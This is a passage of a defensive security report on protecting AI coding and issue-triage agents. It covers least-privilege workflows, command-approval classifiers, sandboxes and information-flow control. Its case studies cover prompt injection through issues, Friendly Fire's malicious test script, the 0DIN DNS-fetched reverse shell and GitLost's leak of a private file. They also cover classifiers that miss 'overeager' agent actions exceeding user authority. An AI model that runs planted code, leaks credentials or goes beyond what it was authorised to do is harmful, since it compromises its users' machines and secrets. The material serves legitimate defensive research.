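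All nine attacks still worked when the agent could not merge changes, because it could still leak a token or publish a misleading review. The restriction does mean that a person has to merge the changes, but this helps only if that person checks the code and not just the agent's comment.

Running the agent only for trusted authors did best in the test, partly because every attack came from an outsider. This restriction would not stop a malicious file that maintainers had already merged, or a request from one of the thousands of accounts that attackers hijacked in November. It also denies outside contributors the automatic review. GitHub can instead hold each outsider's run until a maintainer approves it, but an approved run is as exposed as it would be without the restriction.

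### An issue-labelling agent, before and after

An agent that labels issues does much less than a reviewer and needs only the text of one issue, the project's list of labels and a way to choose from that list. The workflows that Daelman and RyotaK examined gave such agents far more access than that.

| | What these agents had | What the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Write access to issues, and in Google's case also to pull requests | Read-only access to one repository |
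| Secrets | Model key; in Google's case also a cloud token | None within the agent's reach |
| Tools | Shell commands; tools for editing any issue | No shell; one tool that proposes labels |
| Output | Any text, in a public place | At most two labels from a fixed list |
| Instruction files | Whatever is in the folder | The accepted branch's version |
| Trigger | Any GitHub account | An account that the project trusts |

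In the rewritten version, the work is split between an agent that can't change anything and a small ordinary program that can. A stranger reports that exporting a large table crashes the software, and hides a request for the runner's secrets in the report. The workflow then proceeds as follows:

1. A maintainer asks for a label. The workflow checks the maintainer's account and copies the issue's text as it stands at that moment, so later edits have no effect.
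2. The agent starts in a container on the runner, with the copied text and the label definitions from the accepted branch. Its requests to the model go through a proxy, a separate program that adds the API key outside the container.
3. The agent proposes "bug" and "performance".
4. A second job, with no model in it, checks that there are at most two labels and that both are on the list. It rejects anything else.
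5. The second job adds the labels.

The second job needs a token with write access to issues, which also permits editing and deleting them, so the program itself has to limit the job to adding labels. The program must also treat the agent's answer as untrusted. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, classifies agent output that reaches a later script as a separate kind of injection flaw. The program should compare each label with the list as plain text and never paste the label into a command.

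Projects can use GitHub's Agentic Workflows instead of building all this themselves. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agent runs in a container, a proxy holds the model key, and the agent has read-only access to the repository. Once the agent has finished, programs check the type and number of its proposed changes and remove unwanted content, such as links and secrets. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job looks for signs of prompt injection before any change takes effect. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* states that these workflows ignore pull requests from forks unless the project allows them.

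### What each limit stops

| Limit | Attack it stops | Attack it only makes less harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only token for one repository | Changing code or issues; reading other private repositories | Stealing the token, which can then only read |
| No secrets in reach | Stealing the model key or cloud credentials | Running up costs through the proxy |
| No shell | Running commands on the runner | Reading the runner's files with another tool |
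| Fixed list of labels | Publishing data; editing issues; opening malicious pull requests | Forging a verdict, which can now only be a wrong label |
| Instruction files from the accepted branch | Planting guidance in a pull request | None; text in the issue still reaches the agent |
| Trusted trigger | Starting the agent at will | Planting text in an issue that a maintainer later submits |

An agent with a read-only token can still leak whatever it can read. *GitLost* (Levi, Noma Security, July 2026) demonstrated this on a GitHub Agentic Workflow that could read all of an organisation's repositories and post comments. An outsider opened an issue requesting a file from a private repository, and the agent published the file in a comment, despite GitHub's safeguards. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the researchers consider this impossible to fix in code, but a project can still avoid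 it through its settings. Limiting the agent to one repository would have kept the private file out of reach, and allowing it only to add labels would have prevented it from publishing the file.

Labels can carry very little data. With eight labels and a maximum of two, the agent has 37 possible answers: no label, one of eight, or one of 28 pairs. Each run can reveal only about five bits. A key made of 36 random letters and digits contains about 214 bits, so leaking it through labels would take at least 42 runs. That is slow enough to notice, but keeping the key out of the agent's reach prevents the leak entirely.

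An agent without a shell can still do damage if it keeps other powerful tools. Microsoft observed an attacker testing a triage agent whose listed tools could only search files, read them and open pull requests. The attacker filed an issue disguised as a feature request, and the agent opened a pull request that added malicious code to a documentation page. If a maintainer had merged it, the code could have stolen the login session of anyone who visited the page. Limiting the agent to choosing from the fixed list of labels would have stopped this attack because the agent could not have opened a pull request.

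An attacker can still forge the agent's verdict, getting their own report marked urgent or perhaps having a genuine security report marked as a question so that nobody reads it soon. For most projects this is a nuisance that a maintainer can correct in seconds. It is more serious in projects where a label starts another workflow or approves an outsider's text for a more powerful agent. Those labels must not be on the list that the agent can apply. The same caution applies to people. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how a collaborator without write access could get text into a run that a maintainer had already authorised.

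Restricting the trigger to trusted users is the hardest limit to keep, because many projects want such an agent to label every new issue automatically. By default, Claude Code Action and Codex Action start only for people with write access. Daelman found that turning this restriction off in Claude Code Action almost always made it possible to leak a privileged token. That finding applies to agents that hold such a token. If the other five limits are in place, letting anyone trigger the agent mainly exposes the project to cost and wrong labels.

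The cost is manageable. In GitInject's most expensive case, a very long pull request cost the owner $1.11 when Claude Opus 4.7 complied and $0.32 when it refused. A labelling agent can use a cheaper model, read only the first few thousand characters and stop at a daily spending limit. In a small project, a maintainer can start each run. A project with hundreds of new issues a day could reasonably let the agent start automatically, provided that its labels don't trigger anything else.

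## Approving the agent's commands, by a person or by a model

An agent that labels issues can work without a shell, but one that fixes bugs or runs tests usually can't. When such an agent proposes a command, the harness can prompt the user for approval, check the command against a fixed list, or use a second model to assess the risk, and most tools combine all three.

### How a command gets approved

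Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code handles an action when the user has handed approval to a model:

1. A fixed list lets through tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with commands the user has chosen to always allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go through, because the user can review them later in the project's history.
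3. A classifier, itself a language model, checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. Its first pass is quick and errs towards blocking. If that pass objects, a second one reasons through the case and decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

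Codex runs commands freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to cross its boundary, for example to use the network. In Auto-review mode, a separate model grants or refuses that approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. With manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex then found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

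A fixed list is fast and predictable, but it checks only a command's name, not the code the command runs. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run any program. OpenAI advises narrower entries, such as `pnpm run lint`. Even that command can run malicious code, because files in the repository define what `lint` does. Claude Code's auto mode suspends saved rules for package managers' run commands and for interpreters such as Python, so that the classifier checks these commands.

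### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published an attack called "Friendly Fire". Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked coding agents to test the copy's security. The agents ran the program without asking the user.

The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on Codex in Auto-review mode with GPT-5.5. The researchers used four versions of Claude Code, up to 2.1.199, and Codex 0.142.4. They designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other models. They say they repeated it many times but give no success rate.

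The README recommended a script as one of the project's usual security checks. The user had asked for security testing, so running the script seemed to be part of the job. The surrounding files also made the malicious program look like an ordinary part of the project.

The design of Claude Code's classifier may have contributed. To keep planted text from influencing the classifier, Anthropic gives it only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the contents of files the agent has read. This works well against a command that sends passwords to a strange address, which looks wrong whatever prompted it. It also works for a script the agent wrote, because its text is among the agent's actions. But when the agent runs a script that came with the repository, the classifier may see little more than a file name. Its default rules list running code from outside repositories as a risk, but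 they also take into account what the user asked for. The AI Now report does not establish which of these factors mattered most.

Some of the newer models noticed that something was wrong but ran the program anyway. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code.

Milanov and Khlaaf told both companies about the attack, although it falls outside the companies' disclosure policies. Their report mentions no reply. The nearest thing to an answer is probably Anthropic's response to a later report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who got Claude Code to run outside code in auto mode. Anthropic told him that the product was working as designed. He paraphrased the company as saying that auto mode relies on "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee",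 as quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

Friendly Fire is a laboratory demonstration, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no use of it in real attacks. It also required auto mode, which users had to switch on at the time. Five weeks later, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, so many more developers now work in that mode.

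AI Now advises against letting any agent read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or reach sensitive systems. It also argues that the attack undermines the case for using AI in cyber defense. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disputes the second point. He blames a common set-up in which one process can read untrusted text, run commands and reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a safeguard. For a team vetting a library, the two views lead to much the same practice. An agent can find many vulnerabilities by reading the code without shell access, and any code that has to run can run on a disposable machine that holds no credentials.

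### Why running tests is the riskiest request

In Friendly Fire, the user's request helped make the malicious script look routine. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the request matters. The researchers planted malicious code in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, with GPT-5.4, four kinds of task. They also varied the wording of the request (four styles), the agent's skills and rules (three sets) and the method of planting the code (two), for 1,920 runs in all. An attack succeeded if a secret from the test machine reached a fake server.

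| Task | Attacks that succeeded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the agent had to run the tests as when it had to fix a bug, although the malicious code was in a test file in both cases. An agent fixing a bug reads and changes selected files, and may never run the test that contains the attack.

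The comparison with installation is less direct because the malicious code was in a configuration file in those runs. When the agent had read the malicious file, it warned the user in 35.7% of installations but only 11.3% of test runs. Zhu and colleagues think that agents treat configuration files as something to check, but test code as something to run.

This attack works without prompt injection, because the malicious code runs whenever the tests run, even if the developer starts them by hand. Someone asked to approve `npm test` would see an ordinary command, and many developers will have put it on their fixed list of approved commands.

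The wording of the request mattered less. Very short, vague requests lowered the attack success rate from 24.2% to 19.4%, apparently because the agent did less work. In one project it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and never reached the malicious test. This is not a good reason to write vague requests. With requests full of typos, slightly more attacks succeeded and the agent gave fewer warnings, but these differences could be due to chance.

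One of the three sets of skills and rules included security instructions, such as not running unverified code and confirming before any network request. With these instructions, the agent warned the user more often, but the attacks' success rate did not clearly fall. The warning often came after the code had started running. To prevent harm, the harness would have to stop the command as soon as the model raises a concern, which is how Zhu and colleagues recommend building agents.

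GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in the open-source agent OpenCode, and Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code were also most vulnerable when running tests. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code resisted attacks best overall. All the agents could act without approval, so the study doesn't show how many attacks an approval step would have stopped.

### How often people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts.

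Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt with that of a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and did equally well in long sessions.

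Requiring a person's approval as well as the classifier's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people probably take more care on their own machines. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

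A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Without automatic approval, these users' commands would often run with no approval at all.

### Published error rates for automatic approval

Both companies have tested their checks on actions that should be blocked. Some test sets contain attacks, and others contain "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised with no attacker involved.

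| Check | Actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

The rows are based on different actions, so they can't be used to rank the two products. The 17% is also uncertain, since a sample of 52 is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

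False alarms are rare. Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. Auto-review refused 0.9% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since users can approve commands they should have rejected.

Anthropic accepted more misses to get that low rate. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second pass cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. A similar error may have occurred in Friendly Fire, where the user's request for security testing could have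 been treated as permission to run a stranger's program.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* on besthub.dev summarises a stress test with much worse results. With Sonnet 4.6, auto mode let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the kinds it reviews. The test deliberately varied how much an action would affect and how risky it was across 128 scenarios, so ordinary work should produce fewer misses.

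Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, later spent two weeks attacking auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen it. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of these attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set that Apollo had kept back, where it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

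### Training models to resist planted instructions

Automatic approval is a second line of defense, because the agent's own model may first refuse to follow malicious instructions. Developers train models to refuse by giving them tasks in which a file or web page contains planted instructions, and rewarding them for finishing the user's task without following those instructions. The training needs a steady supply of new attacks, and OpenAI has automated the search with GPT-Red, a model it rewards for finding attacks that work.

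Companies publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 tries. The successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so most scenarios would be safer than this and a few much less safe.

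OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 doesn't report results for coding separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, planted in emails, web pages, repositories and other material, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The smaller Luna model had a lower rate of 2.94%, but it was the only model that followed any attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay of hidden comments. Both companies have released newer models since these cards.

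Fixed test sets can overstate a model's resistance to attack, just as they can overstate a detector's recall. The company Trajectory Labs ran 72 fixed scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, mostly to test whether planted text could cause harm such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Rehberger built his own attack on the same model in the same mode and tried three versions five times each. Each version succeeded three or four times. The two tests used different tasks, and Rehberger's was small, but clearly a model that resists every attack in a fixed set may still fail against a determined attacker.

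The Trajectory Labs test also gives little evidence of how much Claude Code's classifier adds. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost none for the classifier to stop. The effect of automated review was easier to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where Auto-review cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. These scenarios involved web browsing and other tools, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model, so the rates may not carry over to malicious repositories. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

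Training seems to have made attacks harder. The programmer Simon Willison describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. He still advises against production systems in which a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

### When to rely on automatic approval

The best argument for automatic approval is that people are bad at reviewing commands. A classifier doesn't get tired, and it leaves the user free to do something else while the agent works. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. Among Anthropic's business customers, developers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, though more active developers may be more likely to choose it. Nearly all of Anthropic's staff use it, according to employees quoted in Willison's *Auto mode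 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The argument against relying on a model to approve commands is that everyone who uses a product has much the same check, so an attacker can practise on a private copy until something works, then use it on many victims. Auto-review's code is public, which makes practice easier but also lets outsiders find and report flaws. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never reviews commands that do harm without leaving it.

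For everyday work in a repository the team knows, automatic approval is probably safer than asking a person about every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers describe auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. Few people can do that hundreds of times a day, but they might do it for a handful of serious actions, such as publishing a package, deleting shared data or changing who has access. For these actions, the approval prompt should show what the command will affect as well as the command itself.

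In an unfamiliar repository, neither a person's approval nor a model's is enough. The command that runs the tests may be dangerous, and a reviewer who sees only that command has no reason to refuse it. The team has to inspect the code first or run it where it can't reach anything valuable.

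## A repository with no malicious code in it, and limiting files and network access

A team that inspects an unfamiliar repository before running it may miss an attack, because the repository itself may contain no harmful code. In June 2026 Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN), which runs a bug bounty programme for AI systems, published an attack whose harmful command was stored outside the repository.

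### The 0DIN demonstration

Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe what happened when Claude Code had to get a newly cloned project running:

1. Claude Code read the set-up notes and installed the packages they listed.
2. It tried to use the software, which stopped with an error. The error message gave an initialisation command to run first.
3. Claude Code ran that command, as most developers would.
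4. The command started a script that fetched a setting from the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. A domain's owner can also store free text there. The script ran that text as a command.
5. The command connected the machine to the attacker's server, where the attacker could now type commands with all of the developer's privileges.

The developer saw two lines of output reporting that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate, so their demonstration shows only that the attack is possible.

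No scan of the repository could have found the final command, because it existed only in the DNS record. The attacker could edit the record at any time without changing the repository, so even a scanner that looked up the record would have retrieved only the text it held at that moment.

A static rule could flag the line in the script that runs whatever the lookup returns, so Hall and Engelbrecht go a little too far in saying that no scanner would ever catch the attack. But the rule would also flag legitimate installers, and it couldn't show what the returned command would do.

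They recommend that agents display the contents of any script a command will run, and anything that script fetches. Cursor does part of this, since its command-review classifier can open a script before deciding, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. The classifier might detect the suspicious line, but it still wouldn't have the contents of the record.

### What a sandbox does to a command

Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic documents in detail, works as follows:

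1. **Start.** The operating system starts the command with restrictions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. A script called by another script has no more access than the first.
2. **Files.** The command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. By default it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Some files in the project are read-only, such as agent settings, MCP definitions and Git hooks, because a command that changed them could get a program started outside the sandbox later.
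3. **Processes.** The command can start other programs inside the sandbox. It can't freely use programs outside it. On macOS, for example, the sandbox blocks the messages that let one application control another.
4. **Network.** The command has no direct connection. It has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which compares the destination's name with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and the user or the auto mode classifier decides on each new destination.
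5. **Credentials.** Claude Code protects only the password files and environment variables that someone has listed. It can block them entirely or replace them with placeholders. With a placeholder, the proxy inserts the real value on requests to chosen sites.

Suppose a team replaces its GitHub token with a placeholder, and a proxy substitutes the real token only in requests to GitHub's API. A malicious test that reads the token gets only the placeholder, while ordinary GitHub commands still work. The test could still use the real token through the proxy, for example to change a repository, so the token should also have few permissions. On macOS, placeholders work for tokens in environment variables but not for those in files, so Claude Code blocks access to those files instead.

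File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent without network limits could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and that an agent without file limits could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Defaults in four products

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Where commands can write | Network access by default |
|---|---|---|---|
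| Claude Code | Off | Once on: the project and a temporary folder | Once on: none until someone approves a destination |
| Codex, on the user's machine | On | The project and temporary folders | None |
| Cursor, in its recommended mode | On for commands that can run in it | The project and temporary folders | A built-in list of 98 entries, plus the user's own |
| GitHub's cloud agent | Runs on GitHub's machines, behind a firewall | Not on the developer's machine | GitHub's own hosts, package registries and similar services |

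Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a developer who has never turned it on has none of its limits on files and network access. Even with the sandbox on, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing or the system doesn't support it, as on native Windows. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start in those cases.

Turning on network access in Codex gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy with a list of domains, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

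Cursor's default mode also leaves private files readable, and its *sandbox.json reference* lists the SSH key folder as always readable in that mode. A stricter mode, added in October 2026, limits commands to the project, approved paths and the system files that common tools need. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes permission profiles, a beta feature that lets Codex users block particular files.

GitHub's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, and GitHub says it does not apply to MCP servers or to the set-up steps that a project configures. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps reviewers notice an attack. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to set the firewall for all their repositories, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall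 settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), but by default each repository still has its own setting.

### Operating-system limits, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it, so the sandbox would not have restricted Miasma's start-up hook or the servers in the TrustFall attack. To restrict those, a team has to run the whole agent in an isolated environment.

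| | Built-in sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it encloses | Shell commands and the programs they start | The whole agent, with its hooks and MCP servers | The whole agent, with its hooks and MCP servers |
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Shared with the host | Shared with the host | Its own |
| Delay | Very little | Starting the container | Booting a second system |
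| What a malicious command can still reach | Most readable files, unless someone blocks them | The project and anything else placed inside | The project and anything else placed inside |

Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation. It also offers a beta package that applies the operating-system limits to the whole Claude Code process without a container. An editor needs the same isolation as the agent, because Miasma's VS Code task ran as soon as someone opened the folder.

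Containers and virtual machines protect the rest of the computer, but not what a team puts inside them. OpenAI warns that if Codex has full access within a container, a malicious project can steal everything there, including Codex's login. Full separation also makes monitoring harder for security teams. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that companies' monitoring software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but this does not replace live monitoring.

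### Running the 0DIN attack against the limits

Hall and Engelbrecht do not report a test with the sandbox on. Anthropic's documentation suggests the following results in Claude Code if the user approves only the package registry.

| Step in the attack | Default limits with the sandbox on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Install the packages | Works | The user approved the registry |
| Run the initialisation command | Works | It is an ordinary program in the project |
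| Fetch the command from DNS | Fails | The lookup cannot leave the sandbox |
| Connect to the attacker's server | Fails | There is no direct connection |
| Read keys and passwords | Works | Nobody has listed them for protection |
| Install a way to return later, such as a new login key | Fails | The files are outside the project |

The attack fails at the lookup. If the lookup succeeded, the fetched command would run. It couldn't reach the attacker's server, but it could still change the project's files.

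Blocking the lookup may not stop the attack, because when a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may propose running it again outside. In manual mode, the user then sees the same ordinary initialisation command and a note that it will run without the sandbox. If the user has a saved rule that allows every `python3` command, the second attempt also runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries, which is worth the inconvenience for an unfamiliar repository.

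An ordinary container with open network access would let the attack succeed, but the attacker would control only the container. If the container held just a copy of the project and no credentials, the damage would be small. With a firewall that also restricted DNS lookups, the attack would fail at the same point as in Claude Code's sandbox.

Set-up steps can bypass these protections. Codex's cloud service runs set-up first, with access to the network and the project's secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts. If a team copied 0DIN's initialisation command into the set-up script, the command would run with access to both. GitHub's exemption for set-up steps creates a similar risk. Teams therefore need to review these scripts as carefully as any other code with access to secrets.

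### Whether the rules cover name lookups

The 0DIN script got its command from a DNS response, so it didn't have to visit the attacker's website. A list of allowed websites won't stop this step if DNS lookups bypass the list. Lookups can also carry data out, because the name being looked up can contain a secret. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw of this kind that Anthropic fixed in 2025.

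Claude Code's sandbox now blocks UDP, the protocol most DNS lookups use, and programs that ignore the proxy can't resolve names. Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in small virtual machines, send lookups through an internal service that enforces the network rules, according to Docker's *Default security posture*. Codex avoids the problem by default because its commands have no network access. OpenAI recommends that users who turn access on and expect hostile DNS add limits at a lower layer.

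The firewall page for GitHub's agent and Cursor's pages on its sandbox don't specify whether the network rules cover DNS lookups. An organisation can find out by having the agent look up a made-up name under a domain the organisation owns. If the request appears in that domain's DNS log, lookups can reach outside servers.

### Measured effects

The clearest measurements are of how often agents' work is interrupted. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, and Cursor found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The companies measured different things, so the two figures can't be used to tell which sandbox is better. Fewer prompts may also lead users to read the remaining ones more carefully.

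There seems to be no published comparison of attack success with and without these sandboxes. Anthropic's closest evidence is an internal exercise in February 2026, in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Along with ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect.

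Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outgoing connections would reliably have stopped this attack, but it does not report repeating the test with those limits on. Under the sandbox's default settings, Claude could still have read the credentials, but it would have needed approval to send them to a new destination.

Similarly, in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, a network allowlist that left out their fake server should have prevented every success they counted, even in test runs. The malicious code would still have run, and it could have damaged the project in ways the experiment didn't measure.

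Sandboxing can disrupt ordinary programming work. Docker does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect to their servers. Git fails on macOS when it connects over SSH. The JavaScript test program Jest may hang unless the user turns off one of its helpers. None of the four companies' documentation gives the share of programming tasks that fail for these reasons.

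Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but a broad exemption can remove much of the protection. For example, Docker Compose starts programs according to a file in the project. If Docker Compose is exempt, the agent can edit that file and then start programs with the user's full access. Giving the sandboxed command access to one more folder or domain is safer when that is enough.

### Tracking where data came from

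A sandbox applies the same limits whether a command came from the user's request or from a malicious README. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, instead track where data came from and restrict what it may influence.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. *CaMeLoT*, a later extension, explains the process (*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks that run before the plan does):

1. A privileged model sees the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out every step.
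2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks those records and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose a user wants to send a confidential design to the reviewer named in the project notes, but an attacker has replaced the reviewer's address there with their own. The attacker can't add a step, because the privileged model never reads the notes. The message would go to the attacker's address, but the policy can block it because that recipient isn't allowed to read the design.

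*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that chooses its steps as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or confidential. It stores untrusted text under a variable name, so the main model can pass the text to a tool without reading it.

If the main model has a question about the text, a separate model can answer it in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may accept such an answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The issue-labelling agent with a fixed list of labels uses the same idea. If the main model opens the full text instead, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted, and the policy can block any that would have serious consequences.

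Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark that simulates agents at work. The counts below exclude cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged.

| Design | Successful attacks without policy checks | Successful attacks with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text mainly helped the agent complete tasks while the checks were on. With the checks on, the basic agent's success rate fell from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 model.

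Costa and colleagues report that hiding text reduced performance by 6.3% with checks off. Their GPT-4o results show much larger losses, such as a drop from 98.8% to 65.0% in banking, so the 6.3% figure may come from a different model. They also labelled data as untrusted based on where the benchmark places its attacks. A real project would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

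*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's negative effect on ordinary tasks as modest and finds it considerably more secure than three simpler defenses.

These results are weak evidence about coding agents, because AgentDojo's tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. A coding agent constantly chooses its next command based on what it has just read. In the 0DIN attack, a strict policy would have stopped Claude Code from choosing the initialisation command based on the error message. It would also have stopped Claude Code from acting on genuine error messages, and acting on those is much of what developers want it to do.

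*Twin Agent* (2026) applies a related design to coding. It uses SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, with planted instructions to write or delete files. Only one of its two agents, the "Safe Agent", can run commands. The other proposes commands that never run. Both agents see the output of the Safe Agent's commands, so the design appears better suited to defending against a malicious issue than a malicious README or error message, which would reach the Safe Agent as output.

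### What a sandbox leaves open

An agent needs to edit the project, so a sandbox can't stop it from adding harmful code there. A planted instruction could make the agent add a backdoor to a login function, for example. The sandbox would restrict that code during tests, but not once someone merges the change and runs it elsewhere. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox, particularly changes to build scripts and tests, which a developer may run straight away.

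Some instruction files are also unprotected. Claude Code's list of protected files includes skills and settings but not CLAUDE.md, and Codex's list omits AGENTS.md. Cursor protects its settings but leaves its rules and skills folders writable. A malicious test could therefore leave instructions for the next session, much as NVIDIA's malicious library did during a build. Comparing these files' hashes with the approved ones before the next session would reveal the change.

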